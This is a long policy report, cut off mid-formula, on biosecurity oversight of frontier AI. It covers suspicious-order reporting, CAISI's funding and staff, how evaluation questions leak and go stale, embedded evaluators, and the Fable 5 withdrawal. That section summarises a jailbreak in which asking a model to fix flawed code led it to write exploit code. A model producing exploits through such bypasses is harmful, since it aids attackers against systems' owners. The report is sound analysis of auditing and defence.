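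Screening requirements for suppliers of synthetic DNA are beginning to return. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House issued a new national policy on synthesis screening on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers that verify customers and sequences. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI developers, so it leaves someone else to connect suppliers' warnings with those from developers. The Federation of American Scientists has argued that a dedicated biosecurity agency would have prototyped a no-fault reporting system for suspicious orders within two years. Such a system would let suppliers report doubts about an order without accusing the customer or admitting a mistake.

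RAND's argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how attackers would behave, and there is no public case of combined signals exposing a biological plot. The scope is also narrow. The interviewer in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes the strategy's focus as events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. The venom and toxin research in Anthropic's report would fall outside that, although Hersman and Nelson would want agencies to hear about it.

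### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency who is now at GovAI, has made the most detailed proposal for a permanent channel. She published it in July 2026, two weeks after the government let Anthropic restore access to two models that officials had forced offline. She called the episode a "pickup game", in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went along.

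The AI Threat Fusion Center that Hersman proposes would exchange company secrets and classified threat data every day. Its analysts would combine the two into risk assessments, run classified evaluations of leading models and give companies a regular way to report suspicious behaviour. It would also advise on whether certain dual-use data were safe to release, and pass on warnings in a crisis. Hersman would start with biology because she sees fairly wide agreement that its risks are approaching, and cyber security already has better channels for sharing information.

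She accepts that companies won't contribute if the centre can be used against them. The firewalls she proposes would stop officials from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and the centre would not do any policing or foreign spying. Companies would provide patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about their models' capabilities and evidence of foreign targeting. They would not hand over identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Companies and government would govern the centre together, so that neither could take information without giving any.

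The ban on identifiable logs protects privacy but makes RAND's plan difficult. The centre could learn that two companies had seen similar behaviour, but often could not tell whether the same person was responsible. A compromise would be to share patterns first. If these looked serious, investigators could obtain a court order for the users' identities and compare the records under a judge's supervision.

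Similarly, a complete ban on law enforcement use would be broken in a real plot, because the centre's analysts would call the FBI if they concluded that someone was about to release a pathogen. It would be better to write that exception down in advance, with a high threshold, than to let companies discover it during an emergency.

Hersman may slightly overstate the gap when she says that existing structures can't provide the classified systems and cleared staff. CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing of particular models, but they don't appear to provide a standing exchange of information about hostile actors. A new centre would also add another office to a field that already has many, though her plan to begin with one subject would help keep it small.

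### Other proposals

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the White House to make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, working with CAISI, the federal "fusion point" for information about AI risk. The fusion point would serve the intelligence community, CAISI and the agencies that defend government networks. Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks* notes that the institute's memo also calls for better sharing between agencies and private companies.

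This would be quicker to set up than Hersman's centre, because a president can assign a task to an office with a signature. It has also looked more likely since the autumn, when President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. But the institute's main example is getting warnings about software flaws to defenders before attackers exploit them. Defenders usually want everyone to install the patch for a software flaw, whereas analysts who learn about a new biological method may want as few people as possible to hear of it. A hub built for cyber security would therefore need separate rules for biology.

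Hersman also cites two other Washington think tanks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing national-security intelligence with the developers of frontier models. The Center for a New American Security, in *Prepared not Paralyzed*, recommends sharing more AI information with the industry. By her account, all three organisations want stronger and more structured channels. Her own proposal goes further by giving companies a share in running the centre and specifying the secure rooms, clearances and legal agreements it would need before opening.

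BIO-ISAC, through which biotechnology companies already share information about threats, is a modest precedent. Food Safety Magazine's *Cybersecurity and Food Defense* reports that, during the spread of H5N1 bird flu, BIO-ISAC gathered early information from agricultural companies and arranged "close-hold" briefings for agencies and industry. A similar body could distribute unclassified tear lines to biotechnology firms and perhaps to universities, but it would be poorly suited to handling an informant's report.

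### The legal objections

Competition law is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. Rivals who pool information can look like a cartel. Hersman cites a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission explained how companies could share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. She also suggests that companies send anonymised data to the centre rather than to each other. A shared list of banned users would be riskier. If one company's mistake led all the others to refuse a virologist, she might lose access to tools her competitors use, and the refusal would resemble a boycott. Each company should therefore decide for itself whether to refuse a user.

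Export controls are harder to deal with because they can penalise the disclosures an agency wants. A company that discovers its model can help with a weapon may hold controlled information. Hersman warns that a laboratory that shares such findings may face civil or criminal penalties, which makes it safer to say nothing. An official centre could clarify who may receive what, but she thinks Congress may have to change the law. Sharing with Britain would raise the same problem.

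Hersman bases her approach to liability on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies that share technical signs of a cyber attack, provided they first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. It doesn't cover suspicious questions about a biological virus. Congress also let the act lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025, so companies can't assume this kind of protection is permanent.

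Too much legal protection encourages companies to over-report. American banks have legal immunity for reporting suspicious transactions and risk penalties for failing to report them. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the Treasury bureau that collects them. AI companies with the same incentives might send the government all 1,000 false alarms. A better law would protect only reports that a qualified person had reviewed, and would not excuse a company that ignored an obvious danger.

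The most serious objection concerns civil liberties. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, but usually not searches a company carries out on its own initiative. If an agency told a company which users to examine, a court might treat the company as the agency's agent and exclude the evidence. Sharing general warning signs, such as those in the nuclear list, is probably safer than asking about a particular account. Even a lawful system might discourage researchers from asking legitimate questions about dangerous diseases.

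Hersman points to the National Counterterrorism Center as a model for oversight and for protecting information about Americans, though its record is not entirely reassuring. In 2012 the attorney general allowed it to keep data on Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years, instead of 180 days. The same year, a Senate subcommittee reviewed reports from the state and local fusion centres that the Department of Homeland Security had supported since the 2001 attacks. The subcommittee found that much of the work was useless, that some of it threatened civil liberties, and that no report had uncovered a terrorist plot.

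Those centres had plenty of information and often sent in reports to show that they were busy. A biological centre could guard against this by publishing each year how many reports it received, how many were about people it later cleared, and how many led an agency to act. It could also tell each company what happened to the reports the company sent, which would help the company's reviewers learn which of their suspicions were wrong.

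## Staff, laboratories and funding for audits

A serious audit of biological AI needs secure computers, a suitable laboratory, test questions that have stayed secret, yearly funding, and staff who understand both biology and machine learning. The United States has plenty of laboratories and much secure computing, most of it built for other purposes. Its greatest shortages are in staff and steady funding, at least at CAISI, the civilian office that is supposed to lead the testing.

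### CAISI's budget

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress allowed "up to" $10 million for CAISI but required NIST, its parent agency, to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, according to the instruction quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST, counts CAISI's money as part of the $55 million.

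Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a $10 million loan from a government technology fund that is spread over two years. Because the loan is temporary, it is poorly suited to paying permanent staff.

The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the year that began in October 2026, partly for testing chemical and biological threats, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. It is unclear whether Congress has agreed. In November, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) still gave CAISI's budget as $10 million a year.

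| Sum | Amount a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Enacted |
| The same with the loan, 2026 | about $15 million | In use |
| House bill to make CAISI permanent | $20 million | Passed in committee, June 2026 |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $28 million | Outcome unclear |
| Estimate by Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | about $100 million | Proposal |
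| UK AISI, as implied by press comparisons | roughly $80 million to $90 million | In use |

Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the funding in his own bill to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the bill's lower figure partly to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for little laboratory testing. A larger trial that could reliably show whether models double novices' success in the laboratory would need about 600 people. If each attended 39 four-hour sessions, as in the Massachusetts trial, and earned $20 an hour, their pay would come to nearly $1.9 million, almost a fifth of the appropriation. Laboratory equipment and supplies would be extra, and CAISI also has to test models for hacking, study Chinese models and write guidance.

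### People who know both fields

CAISI doesn't appear to publish its headcount. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, and that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. If an expert costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and nothing else. Probably no more than a handful of them would work on biology.

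Pay is the obvious obstacle to hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, he wants to attract them for "tours of duty", after which they would presumably return to the private sector. This could work well for machine-learning engineers, who bring fresh knowledge of the models. It suits biological weapons experts less well, because someone who needs a year to get a clearance and learn the classified history has little of the tour left.

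Political vetting has further reduced the pool of candidates. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* says that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, left after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Most people with inside knowledge of a leading model gained it at one of the companies, so a government that excludes them will have trouble hiring. If it hires them, it has to manage their loyalties, shares and job prospects, but that seems easier to solve because other technical agencies ordinarily have rules on share ownership and on working with a former employer.

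To address the shortage, the White House used Memorandum 11 to tell the government's personnel office to "initiate efforts" by 3 October 2026 to establish an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people outside government who would help when needed. It also told agencies to use special hiring and pay rules to recruit technical staff. There is no public sign yet that anyone has joined the reserve.

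A reserve could be very useful for biology if officials gave its members security clearances in advance. A university virologist might spend three weeks a year on secret tests and be ready to help when a company reported an alarming result. But the memorandum refers only to "AI talent" and leaves out biologists, the same omission that Hopkins criticised in the AI Action Plan, so the reserve could easily consist mostly of software engineers. Many of them would also come from the companies whose models they were testing. Officials would need to know each member's employer and investments, and bar members from auditing models made by their own company or its rivals.

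### Secure computers and laboratories

Classified testing needs a computer that can run a leading model without a connection to outside networks. The Energy Department's laboratories have such machines. In 2025 OpenAI put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the laboratory then moved to a classified network. A company can therefore agree to have its model run on such a machine when it trusts the arrangements. Getting time on the machines is harder, because they are also needed for work on the nuclear stockpile.

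In Memorandum 11, the White House ordered a plan for more secure computing, including "an AI test range for national security use cases". The president's science adviser and budget director were to write the plan with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA. The wording suggests a range for testing whether AI used by the military and intelligence agencies is reliable under attack. Testing for biological misuse would need a rather different setup, with a copy of the model with its safeguards off, the biological software an attacker might connect to it, and a set of questions that cannot leave the room. Officials could build one range for both purposes. However, the whole plan is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the memorandum supplied no money for it.

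National laboratories have much larger budgets than CAISI. Los Alamos alone spends about $5 billion a year, several hundred times CAISI's appropriation. Neither the Energy Department nor its laboratories seem to publish how much they spend on testing biological AI, but the pilot with Los Alamos employees suggests that it has been a small part of their work.

Most laboratory tests of AI don't need high containment, because they can use harmless stand-ins for dangerous agents. These are safe to handle in the kind of teaching laboratory that any large university has, and an auditor could rent such a laboratory. High-containment laboratories help auditors check whether a stand-in resembles the real agent, mostly through past work done there. New ones are slow to open and attract lawsuits. Los Alamos built one in the early 2000s and never used it for high-containment work. Existing ones can also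 lose political support. The first Trump administration proposed closing the Homeland Security biodefence laboratory in Maryland, which survived because Congress kept funding it. An audit programme that borrows space in a high-containment laboratory could lose that space if the laboratory closes.

The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a £1 billion investment, announced in 2025, in laboratories to deal with deliberate, accidental and natural outbreaks. The laboratories could support audits of AI, although that isn't their purpose.

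### How secret tests go stale

A set of test questions starts to lose value the first time it is used. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the questions pass through the developer's computers and may stay in its logs. From there they can get into the training data for the next model, which then scores well because it has seen the answers. The Next Web reports that some evaluations leaked into Anthropic's training data. It is unclear whether any of them were biological.

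Publishing sample questions reveals a test's format, which makes it even easier to train for the test, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that the three most common question sets in companies' biological evaluations, including the Virology Capabilities Test, had all been publicly described.

A small leak is hard to spot. Suppose a model can really answer 60% of a 200-question set, but a fifth of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score is

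0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%.

The testers write 100 new questions of equal difficulty, and the model scores 60% on them. With so few questions, chance alone would produce a gap of at least eight points, in either direction, about one time in six, so this gap is less suspicious than it looks.

The testers could learn more by giving both sets to an old model whose training ended before anyone used the first set. If the old model also does worse on the new questions, those questions are probably harder. If only the new model does worse, a leak is more likely. An open-weight model is convenient because nobody can withdraw it or quietly change it.

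Tests also become less useful over time, even if their questions never leak. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the scores no longer distinguish between them. New research can show that an answer once considered correct is wrong. The format can also become obsolete, since written questions are a poor test of an agent that runs software for hours. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result, and called the situation "a mess". More variation requires more repeated runs, which take more computing and staff time.

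Better safeguards can lower a model's test scores without reducing its underlying capability. SecureBio combines several tests into one Bio Capabilities Index. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, also from SecureBio, notes that some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse the questions. The test's maintainers therefore need continuing access to model versions without safeguards.

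SecureBio wants testers to apply the same evaluation in the same configuration to every model, so that scores are comparable. This conflicts with the need to replace questions. School examiners have the same problem, and they usually solve it by keeping some old questions in each new edition to link the scores and retiring the rest on a schedule. That would work here too. Publishing the retired questions that aren't hazardous would let outsiders judge the quality of the test, though only after a few years.

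Developers shouldn't maintain the tests that decide what they may release. A national laboratory could sensibly maintain the classified questions and an independent body the unclassified ones that are kept secret, while CAISI records which version was used to test each model and under what settings. Hopkins advises writing tests for only a few pandemic-level capabilities, which would keep the work manageable, and points out that the companies already run many evaluations themselves.

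The upkeep needn't be expensive. If an expert takes ten hours to write a question and two others spend three hours each checking it, 100 new questions a year would take 1,600 hours and cost $160,000 at $100 an hour. Finding suitable people with the time, and making the work somebody's permanent job, is probably harder than finding the money.

### Three kinds of auditor

The table compares the arrangements for testing. The entries are rough judgements, and a lot depends on the particular contract.

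| | Government institute (CAISI, UK AISI) | National laboratory | Independent body (SecureBio, METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good from companies, weaker from politicians | Similar, but some laboratories have joint projects with AI companies | Good from politicians; depends on companies for access and sometimes income |
| Access to weapons secrets | Through partner agencies | Best | Little or none |
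| Access to company secrets | Through agreements | Usually through CAISI or a special contract | By invitation, on the company's terms |
| Speed | Fast for question sets if staff are free | Slow to arrange, because of contracts and security approvals | Fast once access is settled |
| Cost to the public | Moderate | High | Low if a charity or company pays |

CAISI's experience in 2026 shows that a testing agency needs more than speed and skill. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable days before the administration forced them offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Company reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some in confidence, though the companies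 had little reason to leave them out.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of NIST, or even to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. Moving to the Energy Department would give CAISI easier access to biologists and classified computing. But that department's laboratories also want to use the companies' models for science, so it would have a conflict of interest of its own.

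Independent bodies can protect commercial secrets reasonably well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information restricted to a small group within METR. Such a system doesn't give auditors access to classified material, so a biological auditor without security clearances has to rely on public sources for information about potential attackers.

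Auditors also need income. METR says in its *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free usage. SecureBio has closer commercial ties to AI companies because it licenses tests to them. According to *SecureBio*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of an Anthropic safety document, the organization also helped develop several of the tests that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, one of them with the consulting firm Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science.

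No national laboratory, independent reviewer or CAISI team can do a complete biological audit alone. A combination might work, with a national laboratory running the secret tests, an independent reviewer examining the company's argument and publishing a conclusion, and CAISI arranging access and keeping the records. If companies paid into a common fund and CAISI chose the reviewer, the reviewer would have less reason to please any one company. Six companies paying $5 million each would provide $30 million, twice what CAISI had in 2026.

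### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can watch how staff reach a decision and look for evidence that the company didn't think to provide. In biology, an evaluator could read the experts' original comments on a model as well as the company's summary of them.

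By October Anthropic had set up the beginnings of such a scheme. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
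| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

Six METR staff have Anthropic's highest level of access, with company hardware and office space. SecureBio, the biological specialist, has the lowest. It is now reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish its review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. It is understandable for a company to try out a partner first, but SecureBio will be writing its review while Anthropic decides whether to expand its access.

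Even the highest tier excludes customer data. Anthropic has a good privacy reason for this, but the evidence for its five cases of suspicious biological use came from customers' conversations. METR's staff couldn't check from the inside how often the biological classifier misses something in real use. Letting a reviewer see a random sample of conversations with names removed would partly solve this.

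Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic's investment would average at least $200 million a year. That is about 13 times CAISI's 2026 funds, although it covers much more than audits.

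OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessments deal mainly with whether models behave as their developers intend during training and internal use, and none concerns biology. They are also short, with Apollo placing six people at OpenAI for four months and Transluce's first assessment lasting six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access is much less than Altman pledged, since the evaluators can't read internal chat and can speak only to certain staff. He adds that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

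So far, the embedded schemes have contributed more to the study of misbehaving AI than to biology, partly because the year's incidents involved AI agents breaking into computer systems rather than anyone releasing a pathogen.

### Testing the models the government buys

SecureBio proposes that the government require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted a model for testing and then dealt with the risks would get some protection from lawsuits (a safe harbour). The purchasing requirement is attractive in practice because the government can set conditions as a buyer without creating a regulator, and the leading companies all want federal business.

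The requirement would cover most of the big general-purpose models, because the government buys nearly all of them. It would miss the academic tools that worry RAND's analysts, which agencies can download for free, unless "deploys" were defined to include them. It could also become a formality, because an agency buying a chatbot to summarise planning documents has no interest in virology and would accept any certificate. The contract would need to name the version tested, require a new test after major changes, and require that the findings go to CAISI as well as the purchasing office.

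Congress would probably have to create the safe harbour, and someone would have to decide what counts as dealing with a risk. If a company could get protection by passing an easy test, it would look for the most lenient tester. SecureBio has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for the new work, but it is right that companies now define the scope of their own tests.

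More lawmakers are considering licensed auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations, expert bodies that would award a seal of approval after checking models that developers volunteered. Under a draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act, a relocated CAISI would license such bodies. According to Transformer, the draft would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. That would still be a stronger duty than any now in force. A sudden national requirement might mainly produce hurried audits, because it would create a lot of demand for people with the rarest combination of skills.

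### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which it calls the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. The announcement does not describe the lab as an auditor, though the name suggests one.

The lab's mission is to strengthen biosecurity with advanced AI, according to the government text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. Its first projects will aim to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with public and animal health agencies and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and for AI-designed drugs.

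| Source | Commitment to the lab |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with trusted access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration; will "look to provide" trusted access to models |
| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its biological models, and expertise |

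The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. The government hopes to attract philanthropic money as well. The government hasn't yet named the committee, and its announcement doesn't give a director, a location or the number of years the £100 million has to cover.

Under these plans, auditing models remains UK AISI's job, not the lab's. The same package gave UK AISI an extra £120 million, more than the lab's own public funding. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes UK AISI as the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating leading models. Another £65 million will go to biological surveillance and countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

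The lab could still help auditors indirectly. Its scientists will use the most capable models every day for real biology and will learn the models' strengths in ways that are hard to capture with question sets. Some of them may later work for UK AISI. In the short run, though, the lab and UK AISI will compete for the same few people, and the lab can offer biologists the more appealing job of making vaccines.

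The lab's own work may also need auditing, because a model that predicts immune escape for vaccine makers has a capability of concern. If UK AISI reviewed the lab's riskier models before training, Britain would have an early trial of the kind of review Hanke and colleagues want.

Company support would limit the lab's independence if it ever became an auditor. The companies have promised two-thirds of the announced £300 million. Their contribution would cost them less than its stated value, because a company can supply credits for less than their list price, and the lab can spend them only on that company's products. The lab would still depend on the companies more than their share of the funding indicates, since a research programme built around one company's model would be expensive to move. If a company left, the government's cash would let the lab pay its staff, but the lab might lose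 months of work.

For vaccine research this is a fairly ordinary commercial risk, but it becomes more serious if a scientist at the lab discovers that a supplier's model gives dangerous help. The terms of trusted access, which neither the government nor the companies have released, could determine whether the scientist may publish the result or even show it to UK AISI. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on behalf of Anthropic, also used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. That connection is a good reason to put the duty to report such findings to UK AISI in the lab's founding documents before it starts to rely on the credits, though it isn't evidence of anything improper.

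## Agencies as customers, enforcers and military bodies

The scientists at Britain's new lab will rely on companies whose models they may need to criticise. Some American national laboratories already rely on such companies. The US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, can also force a model off the market, and the Pentagon wants the same companies' models for military operations. An agency with a second role wants something from a developer besides an accurate test result, and the developer will adjust how it deals with the agency because of this.

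### Buying from OpenAI

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for life-science research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme OpenAI launched the next month for people who defend against outbreaks and biological attacks. Outside developers can get sponsored access and technical support to build tools such as outbreak models and DNA screening. Selected US government bodies and allied partners can get access for public health and biodefence missions.

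OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, gives the main conditions for government use of the model. Government teams use it for defined missions, with authorised users, data protections and expert review of the results. OpenAI monitors use as it thinks appropriate and can narrow or revoke access. The plan rules out dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes pathogens more harmful) but allows threat assessment.

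The first users of the model include Lawrence Livermore, which is looking at how AI could help its scientists design and test medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that does much of its work for the Pentagon, plans to build the model into a protein-engineering platform. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, also has access. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name any military command or intelligence agency as a user.

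OpenAI has a lot of discretion for a supplier, because it decides who qualifies. It judges applicants from any country on their mission, expertise, governance and safeguards, and neither document describes an appeal for those it rejects. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that control over who uses AI turns companies into gatekeepers, although their commercial incentives may not match public objectives.

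Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) worry in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that a narrow choice of trusted defenders would favour institutions with prestige, cloud contracts and government connections. They would first choose people who can reduce the risk in practice, such as DNA screening teams, diagnostic laboratories and scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks. OpenAI's first group partly fits this approach because it includes a DNA screening start-up, but its best-known members are large American institutions.

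### Can a buyer judge its supplier?

Los Alamos shows how far the roles can overlap. It developed biological evaluations with OpenAI and put one of the company's models on its Venado supercomputer. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promised more to the national laboratories and to universities working with them:

- $4 million in access to its coding tool for about 2,000 researchers
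- $3 million in model use for two research campaigns
- up to $10 million in further model use for $2.5 million

Selected laboratory biologists will get GPT-Rosalind. Trusted laboratory leaders will get some models early so that they can prepare "workflows, evaluations, and infrastructure".

At list prices, the gifts and discounts come to at most $14.5 million, or about 0.3% of what Los Alamos alone spends in a year. They seem unlikely to lead a laboratory director to bury a bad result. Laboratories are more likely to become dependent on a developer through the work itself. If Livermore spends a year connecting GPT-Rosalind to its simulations and experiments, a scientist who reports that the model gives dangerous help may be asking OpenAI to restrict a tool that colleagues use every day. The scientist may also wonder whether a harsh report will affect the laboratory's early access to the next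 model.

People who use a model for months learn things that a short test would miss. Livermore's scientists will find out whether a model's suggestions work in real experiments. The Applied Physics Laboratory will see how well a general reasoning model works with specialised protein tools, a combination that few evaluators have the equipment to study.

Users' experience is limited as evidence because they work on defensive tasks, without a comparison group, and don't usually try to break the safeguards. Their feedback goes to OpenAI, and the published plans don't require them to send it to CAISI as well. A defence laboratory's questions also reveal which threats worry it, so if it uses a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier may learn more about the laboratory than the laboratory learns about the model. Running the model on a classified machine avoids this, but then OpenAI can't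 monitor for misuse.

A buyer can provide useful evidence for an audit, but someone else should write the conclusion. The laboratories could keep a log of surprising successes and send it to CAISI every few months. This would take little effort and would record knowledge that otherwise stays with individual scientists.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department also administers export controls, through its Bureau of Industry and Security. On 12 June 2026, Secretary Lutnick used them against Anthropic's newest models. He acted over cyber security, but the episode matters to anyone considering telling the department about a biological weakness.

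| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few cyber-security partners |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly tells the White House that users can bypass Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for foreign access; Anthropic turns both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
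| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations concerns the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

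The order covered foreigners everywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. It treated access by foreigners inside the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so Americans lost access to the models too. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that the letter threatened criminal charges.

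It is doubtful that sending a prompt to a model and getting an answer counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and that a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. In 2016 the bureau said that theoretical or potential access to technology was not a release. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But engineers can also, with much effort, reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, and the regulations don't treat supplying that version as a deemed export.

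Mayer Brown adds that three opinions the bureau published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 supported treating remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. A bill to extend the controls to remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought the bureau lacked the power. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains that a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned. The case therefore ended without a ruling on the question.

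#### Two accounts of the trigger

The government's version came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to the president. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports Sacks as saying that officials had told Anthropic about a jailbreak, and that Dario Amodei had called it minor and refused to fix it. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes another official describing the controls as a "last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". After about a day of talks, officials reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

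Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, said the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

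Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reported that Amazon researchers had used the technique to find several software flaws and, in one case, had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

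Both sides agree that a bypass existed and that Anthropic considered it minor. They disagree about whether Anthropic was right or just being stubborn. Its comparison with other models is the best public evidence of how serious the bypass was, but the company ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. The government hasn't published a comparable analysis.

The government may also have had a second motive. Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The regulation on military-intelligence users fits that concern much better than it fits a bypass found by Amazon researchers. If the suspicion was the real reason, the government may have had evidence it couldn't show Anthropic.

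In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Transformer also found little sign that CAISI's earlier work influenced the decision. Because CAISI's findings were unpublished, Anthropic and the bureau could each cite the agency in support.

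### Does the power to punish discourage disclosure?

Suppose a company discovers that its model gives dangerous biological help and cares only about money. It will report the problem if

p × L < q × M,

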